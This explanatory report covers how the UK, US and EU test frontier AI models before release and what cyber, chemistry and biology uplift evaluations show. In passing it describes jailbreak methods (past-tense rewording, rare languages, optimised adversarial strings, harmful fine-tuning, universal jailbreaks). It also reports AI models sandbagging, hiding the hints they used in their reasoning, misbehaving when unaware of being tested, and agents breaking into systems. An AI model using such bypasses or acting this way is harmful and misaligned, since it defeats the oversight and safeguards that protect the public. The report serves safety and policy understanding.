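# How governments can evaluate frontier AI models and prepare for AGI while dealing with present harms

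## Why governments began to test AI models

Since late 2023 a handful of governments have employed people to test the most capable AI models, often before their public release. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has a testing centre inside the Commerce Department, which has had three names in three years and is now called CAISSI. The European Union has the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the bloc's AI Act. Staff at these bodies give a model tasks, record what it does and try to get round its protections. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation, and testing before public release is called pre-deployment testing.

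### The terms

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from drafting letters to writing software, while older systems did one thing, such as ranking search results. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were frontier models at the end of 2025, but a year later newer models had overtaken both.

Because the frontier moves, some rule-makers have tried to define it by a number, usually the amount of computation used to train a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, points out that a limit on training computation misses the capability developers can now add by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng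 and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the China-based World Internet Conference, therefore defines the frontier by capability alone.

The US government uses a narrower category. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created the label "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

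Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A single AGI system could, for example, do the jobs of an accountant, a programmer and a solicitor. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that could do most office jobs but failed at some simple visual puzzles might be AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by Bengio and colleagues'. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual US defence law, orders the Pentagon to plan for systems "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", but its definitions clause does not include AGI.

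Present harms are those already happening, such as fraud, discrimination, sexual deepfakes and damage to users' mental health. Some don't require a frontier model. For example, a teenager can use an image generator to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude. Bengio and colleagues find such abuse well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common or severe it is.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm that is hard to reverse. The usual example is a model that coaches a novice through making a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out in their own tests. Another example is loss of control, in which AI systems begin to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities this would require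 but were improving in some of them.

Long-term risks are those whose main effects lie further in the future, whether they come from a single catastrophe or build up slowly. For example, if people in hospitals and power companies let AI make more and more of their judgements, after some years too few of them might be able to notice its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues call effects on that scale highly speculative, although early evidence links reliance on AI tools to weaker critical thinking. Not all catastrophic risks are long-term, since an attacker with help from AI could cause a catastrophe next month.

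Qiao and colleagues match each kind of harm to a different response. They recommend quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms and sustained monitoring for harms that accumulate slowly. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, they want tests before deployment, with capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards) set in advance. Police and banks can learn about a new type of fraud from its first victims, but waiting for victims is not an acceptable way to learn about engineered pandemics.

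### Three kinds of evaluation

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Testers set tasks with checkable outcomes, such as finding known security flaws in programs, and count how many the model solves. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, so testers also work on elicitation, the use of prompts, tools or extra training to get a model's best performance. High scores can also mislead, because models sometimes answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts that would fail in practice. The US centre concentrates on capabilities, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists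 cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its examples of "demonstrable risks".

A second kind of evaluation measures a model's tendencies, or propensities, meaning how it behaves when it could act in several ways. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why tendencies need to be tested separately from abilities. Researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so benchmarks alone would not have revealed the change. Tendencies are also hard to detect because models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when evaluated, which researchers call sandbagging.

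Safeguard evaluations measure how well a model's protections hold. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them, and testers then try to get past these protections, a practice known as red-teaming. Researchers have got past refusals with tricks as simple as putting a harmful request into the past tense, writing in a language that was rare in the training data, or breaking the request into small steps. The weight a safeguard result deserves depends on how the developer releases the model. If users can reach it only through the company's servers, the company can watch for misuse and tighten the filters later. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model, so the risk depends almost entirely on what the model can do.

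### The case for public testing

Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. They know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and what their internal tests found, and they publish only part of it. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets, but Bengio and colleagues note that withholding this information can also hide the use of unlicensed or copyrighted data. Outsiders cannot learn what is missing by rebuilding a model to see how it behaves, because developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

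AI companies also evaluate their own models. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risk as their models improve. Each company chooses its own thresholds and usually runs the tests itself. Even companies acting in good faith face pressure to shorten testing, because a competitor may be about to release something better, and holding a model back for another month risks losing customers.

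Developers also do not bear all the consequences of failure. The victim of a sexual deepfake suffers the harm herself, and it is unclear whether she can recover anything from the developer, because responsibility is spread across the company that trained the model, the one that built the app and the person who used it. A biological attack would cause more damage than any company could pay for. Economists call such harms to others externalities, and they are the usual reason for public safety rules in other industries.

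All of this supports testing by outsiders, but not necessarily by governments. A well-funded independent laboratory could meet much of the need. Governments mainly add secret knowledge and legal authority. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, testers need to know which steps real weapon-makers find hard, and states classify much of that information. The US centre draws on such expertise through a taskforce that began with specialists from defence, energy, homeland security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A legislature could also make cooperation compulsory, which no private laboratory can do.

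### The case against

Governments may be bad at testing AI models. The best models improve noticeably from month to month while major legislation takes years, and Bengio and colleagues report that some public institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. The UK is the main counterexample, and it shows that a state can acquire the skill, although few have. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion piece largely favourable to AISI, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models and attracting top technical staff for less than private firms pay.

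The science of evaluation is also immature, a deeper problem that better staff would not solve. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. Engineers in older safety-critical industries can often show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability, but nobody can yet do this for a frontier model. Companies face this problem as much as governments do, but it matters more for a public tester because people may take an official pass as a guarantee.

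Government testing can also delay the release of useful models. Trump's order opens with a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". Under its voluntary scheme, the government may examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out reading the scheme as a licensing requirement. The trade publication TechTarget still warned that review could slow releases and that firms with government contracts might feel unofficially obliged to take part. Delay can do harm, since a model that finds software flaws also helps the people who patch them. Thirty days is a modest delay for a model that could do serious damage but a wasteful one otherwise, so it matters a great deal which models officials choose to cover. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*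 (2026) that the review may be too short to identify the risks or that major developers may decline to take part.

Critics also fear that testing will favour large firms, which have lawyers and contacts in government and can absorb a month's delay more easily than a start-up can. This objection is weaker for frontier models, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to have it tested. It would be stronger if governments extended the same demands to smaller developers. Early access is a more immediate concern. Under the US order, officials and developers together choose which "trusted partners" receive covered models first. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that there are no published criteria for this choice. It adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model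 and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. People make a similar complaint about the companies. The White House finalised the testing framework in August 2026 without making it public, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Neither side has much hard evidence, because the practice is so new. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to harm. Testing appeals to governments partly because it produces evidence without committing them to restrict anything.

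### The first institutes

The institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and also recognised wider concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy. They commissioned the scientific assessment that Bengio now chairs. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute that month, and the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

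At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks saying at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The pledges were voluntary and no regulator enforced them, but the published thresholds would give government testers something to measure models against. NIST records that the British and American institutes later tested a model jointly before its release, and that the US government hosted the first meeting of an international network of institutes in San Francisco. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies.

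The institutes' names then changed with the politics. In February 2025 the UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's title. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently because of a September 2026 order in which Trump told the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to the president's dislike of the word "artificial". The new term may confuse readers of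 US documents, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, whereas the official "SI" covers any AI.

### What models can do in late 2026

The dangers discussed at Bletchley were mostly forecasts. Bengio and colleagues found that by the end of 2025 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In late 2026 they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, Qiao and colleagues reported that some frontier systems match or exceed the human baseline on particular kinds of complex task, and that companies are connecting models to tools and permissions that let them act as well as answer. During 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of companies and at least one government. An error in a chatbot's answer does little damage until a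 person acts on it, but an agent with network access can do damage before anyone reads its output. That leaves less time to discover a dangerous ability after release, and models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

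## How governments get access to models

How much testers can learn about a model before its release depends on the access its developer gives them. With an ordinary account, they can type requests and read the answers. With the fullest access, they can copy the model, train it further, examine its internal calculations and question the engineers who built it. Governments usually get something in between. Companies grant this access voluntarily in the United States and the United Kingdom, while the European Union has had an enforceable right to demand it since August 2026.

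### Levels of access

Black-box access lets an auditor query a model and see its outputs, but nothing more. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) and the documents and data behind it. Without these, the paper argues, an audit can miss serious failures and give a false impression of safety.

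Queries can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at proving that it lacks one. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of every 10,000. A tester would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. A product with ten million conversations a day would give dangerous help in about 1,000 of them.

Testers using an ordinary account also cannot tell which part of the product is responsible for an answer. If a chatbot does not explain how to grow a pathogen, the model may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Developers can help by giving testers a version without the refusals and filters, which shows what a successful attacker could get from the model. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given the British and American institutes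 versions of its systems with different amounts of protection, along with documents about how the safeguards worked. One attack that testers found led the company to restructure those safeguards.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary of it. Testers who can read the full text may find passages where a model writes that it is probably being tested, or plans to cheat. But the text doesn't always include everything that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the right answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

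Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. It lets testers find out what an attacker could make the model do. Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. This test is essential for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them after release.

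A tester with a copy of a model's weights can calculate, instead of guessing, how each small change to a prompt would alter the probability of a harmful answer, and keep making the most promising changes. Zou and colleagues (2023) did this with open-weight models and found strings of seemingly random characters that got past the models' refusals. Many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen, so testers who rely on hand-written tricks may underestimate attackers. Testers with weights can also examine and alter a model's internal activity while it runs, which they cannot do through queries alone. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

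Testers need information from inside the company to answer some questions. Training records can show whether the test questions were in the training data. If they were, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Unpublished test results may contain a warning, and staff can tell testers which checks they rushed.

Testers who see only models nearing release will also miss how companies use unreleased models internally, sometimes for months. Developers may let these models work on the company's own code and computers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., Apollo Research, 2025) argues that internal use can create serious risks that nobody outside the company can notice. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal use among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

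Casper and colleagues are right that querying a model is not enough to evaluate it, but deeper access helps only people with the time and tools to use it. Methods for interpreting a model's internal calculations are still immature. A team with two weeks and no tools built for that model would probably learn more from a version without safeguards than from a copy of the weights. The best argument for giving outside testers the weights is that they will never develop those tools if they cannot practise on frontier models.

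### The United States

The American government had some access to models before Executive Order 14409. NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company and did not require anyone to publish the results. The order, issued in June 2026, added a second channel that deals only with cyber abilities and gives the NSA the leading technical role.

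The process starts with classified benchmarks. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop them with other agencies and use them to measure how good a model is at advanced cyber operations. They also set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

A developer can then ask whether its model qualifies, even while the model is still in development. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before deciding. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a company may not know in advance whether its model will meet the criteria, because they are secret. It adds that a foreign developer may run into difficulties at home if it gives a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

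If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government up to 30 days to review it. Trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model next and the public gets it last, so officials could finish their review well before the public release. The White House order does not specify how much access the government should get. Either a login for the ordinary product or a copy of the weights would satisfy its wording.

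The order bars mandatory licensing or preclearance, so it sets no conditions for the public release that follows. An agency concerned by what it found could share its assessment with the developer and try to persuade the developer to delay the release, but it could not use this order to require a delay.

Many of the practical details are presumably in the framework that officials completed around the 1 August deadline and kept from the public. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is not classified, although its benchmarks and thresholds are. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Keeping all of it secret is hard to justify. Publishing the benchmarks could help a developer or a hostile state train a model to evade them, but publishing the rules on depth of access and on who may see the results would not. Without those rules,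 Congress cannot judge whether 30 days is enough, because that depends on what testers can do in that time.

### The United Kingdom

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, but by April 2026 it had tested more than 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister responsible (Narayan, 2026). A minister also told MPs, in a debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, that the institute had worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including on Anthropic's Mythos. Access seems to have been patchier at first. In 2024, Computer Weekly wrote that a Commons committee was worried about reports that some developers had not let the institute see their models.

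The Labour government that took office in July 2024 planned to legislate on testing. Its first King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. According to the campaign group ControlAI, Labour also promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. More than two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Breese (2026) reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that ministers have had trouble agreeing how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

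The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a narrow law on frontier safety but opposes making AISI the regulator, because this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. An engineer may show a half-finished safeguard to a researcher who wants to help fix it, but will be more careful with an inspector who might impose a penalty. This is a reasonable argument against giving AISI itself powers of compulsion, but a separate regulator could still require companies to admit AISI's testers.

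The voluntary system failed in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on reports in Politico and the Telegraph, write that access resumed after 17 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) described talks with the companies and the US government to "retain access" and confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The failure had little to do with trust between AISI and the companies. They had apparently been willing to provide access all along, but the US government had more influence over them than the British government did.

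The same statement announced that ministers were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that the changes might address loss of control as well as ordinary hacking. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would later make detailed rules under the act, known as secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

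Critics think the clause reaches much further. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer counts as one of its critical suppliers, wherever the developer is based. On this reading, the government could inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run tests and impose sanctions if it did not comply. Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps a single day for debate.

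The two descriptions are compatible, because a power that ministers want for investigating incidents can also be broad enough for routine inspection. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would not give AISI a general right to see new models before release. It would cover developers through their customers in essential services, and an unreleased model has no such customers yet. A regulator might get access to an unreleased model if its developer already supplied an older one to a hospital or a power company, but that would depend on how ministers wrote the secondary legislation.

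The bill was not yet law in early December. Ministers had introduced it in 2025 after years of preparation. In October the House of Lords defeated the government twice, Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. One of the votes called for regular reviews of whether the legislation was fit for purpose. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

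### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the companies are based, and adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs long in advance, the Commission can learn of a model before its training is finished.

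Developers must also keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the EU AI Office on request. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to send the office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model, though the office may allow a short delay.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check whether a company is complying. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

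Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission test the model itself when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may request access through an API (the interface that lets one program send requests to another) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or versions without safeguards. The quoted phrase seems broad enough to include them, but a company could challenge that reading in court.

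These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. They are much stronger than any the UK or US government has, but the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It also largely exempts models that a company uses only internally, provided that this use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. The Commission may therefore know that a powerful model exists, and who is training it, for months before it has a clear right to test the model.

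### One model, three routes

Suppose a Californian company trains a large new model over the winter of 2026–27. It plans to give the model to trusted partners on 15 March 2027 and release it to everyone, including Europeans, on 15 April. The company cooperates with all three governments and has signed the EU's code of practice. The British clause is not yet in force.

| Date | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
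|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins | The company may ask whether the model will count as a covered frontier model | AISI knows what the company chooses to share | The company must notify the Commission that the model will pass the computation threshold |
| 13 February | Access begins, 30 days before the release to partners | No access yet | No access |
| 1 March | Testing continues | Access begins, on terms that AISI and the company have agreed | No access |
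| 15 March | The review ends and trusted partners receive the model | Testing continues | No access |
| 15 April | The public version is available | The public version is available | The Commission receives the risk report and can demand more documents |
| Summer | Any further private access depends on the company | Any further private access depends on the company | The Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it |

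The American and British testers finish before the public release, in time for the company to fix the problems they find. AISI has 45 days, or 31 if the White House again asks the company to wait until the American review is over. The Commission gets a risk report on the day of the release. If that report conceals a serious problem, Europeans may have used the model for months before officials can test it privately.

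If the company refuses to cooperate with anyone, the American order imposes no penalty, and officials would have to test the public version in April like everyone else. The company might still hesitate to refuse. Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary schemes with many participants will become an informal standard and that firms outside them may come under pressure. The administration also has stronger tools than this order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities.

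In Britain, AISI would also have to wait for the public version, and it could do nothing about the refusal. If the October clause became law and the company's earlier models were in use at British power stations, a regulator might be able to demand an inspection and seek sanctions. Enforcement could be difficult because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models.

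Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for failing to give access to a model for evaluation, whether or not the model is dangerous. It can also restrict the model's sale. The company could lawfully avoid the Commission's demands only by keeping the model off the European market.

### The companies' objections

Developers' first concern about giving governments access is protecting trade secrets. Testing the finished product reveals little that a paying customer could not discover, but the Congressional Research Service expects participants in the American scheme to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attacks on its safeguards, all of which would be valuable to competitors. The American order therefore applies rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and non-disclosure to this access, although Ropes & Gray advise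 companies to study the terms before they opt in. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials and the experts they appoint to protect trade secrets, including source code. Casper and colleagues compare AI auditors with auditors in other industries, who routinely see confidential material under contracts that penalise disclosure.

Leaks are a more serious problem, because a contract does not stop a foreign intelligence service. Stolen weights are as hard to recall as openly released ones. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models will become an attractive target. The best protection is to let testers use the weights without possessing them. Casper and colleagues suggest that testers could send their programs to the company's servers and get back only the results, or work on site on company-controlled machines.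 Either arrangement would allow fine-tuning and a good deal of research on the model's internal workings.

Governments have secrets too. If testers run classified questions about weapons on the company's servers, its staff may be able to read them, and the company could train its next model to do well on them. These tests need a secure facility that both sides trust, which is expensive and takes time to set up. Most other tests don't need one, so governments could reserve it for the few that do.

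Information can also leak from one government to another. The British government proposes to restrict international sharing under the cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

Of the objections, delay affects users most directly. Smith cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith blames regulatory friction. The AI Act may account for part of the gap between the two figures, but the UK had no law on frontier models, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial choices. The figures also cover Europe's rules as a whole, and the Commission's power to test models cannot account for much of the gap because it does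 not hold up releases.

Testing before release can cause delay, which the American order limits with its 30-day maximum. Companies can reduce the delay further by letting testers start on a nearly finished version of the model. Late changes can alter the model's behaviour, so testers then have to repeat part of their work on the final version. The repeated tests should go faster because the testers have already prepared their tools.

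## How a government evaluation works, and what it can show

In April 2026 AISI tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too powerful for general release, could attack computer networks. The work, described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, followed the usual order of a government evaluation. Testers describe how harm could occur, choose tasks that represent it, and find out how well people do on those tasks. They then get the best performance they can from the model, score its attempts, and write a judgement, which often has to be narrower than the score suggests.

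### One evaluation from start to finish

Testers need to define a threat before they can choose a test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends naming the harmful outcome, the person who would cause it, what that person can already do, and the bottleneck that the model would remove. In a cyber evaluation, the outcome might be the takeover of a company's network. The attacker might be a gang that has bought an employee's stolen password but has nobody skilled enough to get from that employee's laptop to the central servers. The model would remove the bottleneck if it found that route, but not if it only explained what a server is, which the gang could learn from a search engine.

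AISI can't attack a real company, so it tests models on substitutes. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to find a hidden string of characters. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks, in four tiers of difficulty, that test specific skills in isolation. A real attack involves dozens of connected steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a route through them. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over.

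The scores mean little unless testers know how people would do on the same tasks. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience they require, with an expert-level task typically needing ten years in the field, and it estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. Both the grades and the time are based on experts' estimates of the work involved. In biology, AISI has measured a baseline directly by giving its open-ended questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38%. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%.

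The next step is elicitation. Testers use a version of the model without its usual refusals and filters, and build a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and use other tools. They also set a budget in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos had 100 million tokens for each attempt at the range. The scaffold can affect results a good deal. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two weeks spent improving the scaffold of one leading model. The model's success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens as with a basic scaffold to reach the same score.

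Models respond differently each time, so testers repeat each task. Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts and finishing 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Because ten attempts is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos's true success rate on The Last Ones is wide, from about 7% to 65%.

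The choice of score also affects the impression a result gives. A common measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in k attempts. By that measure Mythos solved the range, although it failed seven times out of ten. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that pass rates don't show how a model reached its answer. Two models with the same rate may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress, so testers have to read records of what the models did.

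AISI judged that Mythos could, without human help, attack at least small and weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. The institute would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. AISI said this showed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office computing that came before the industrial part.

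### Automated tasks and expert attackers

Most government tests are automated, with a program or another model marking the answers, which makes it practical to run them on dozens of models. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. The questions could come from an honest chemist or from someone making a weapon, unlike the openly harmful requests used in earlier tests. About 30 frontier models were right roughly half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time.

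That score doesn't show whether a novice could make anything dangerous with a model's help, since one wrong answer in three could ruin a synthesis. The results on refusals are more useful. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. This is defensible when the benefit is large and the risk small, but Scale's researchers found that the models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

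Expert red-teaming costs more because skilled people have to invent the attacks. AISI's red team looks for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. By the end of 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested. Because the team always succeeded, AISI began to report how long the work took. The team broke one model's safeguards in ten minutes with a method that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method.

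Those two results concern requests about biological misuse, which companies guard against better than almost anything else. AISI often found safeguards in other areas much easier to get past, and basic tricks worked on some recent systems. Safeguards also do not automatically improve as models become more capable. In data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The rest presumably depends mostly on how much effort companies put into their defences.

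### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures whether people do a dangerous task better with a model's help. Researchers recruit novices and assign them at random to two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use AI models. Random assignment should make the groups similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the models. The judges should not know which group produced the work they are marking.

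AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times higher for people with a frontier model than for people with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have.

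*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also found a large effect. Novices answered biology questions and did computer-based design tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI scored higher than the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The sample was small, with ten people doing all the written and multiple-choice tests and 47 others doing the programming tasks.

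Growing a virus takes much more than good instructions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The novices attempted five tasks that resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to find the right methods and materials themselves. Half could use the best AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

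The trial leaves open the possibility that the models helped. With only nine successes in all, the researchers could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. Growing cells was the most common success, managed by 69% of the AI group and 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the other group. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning.

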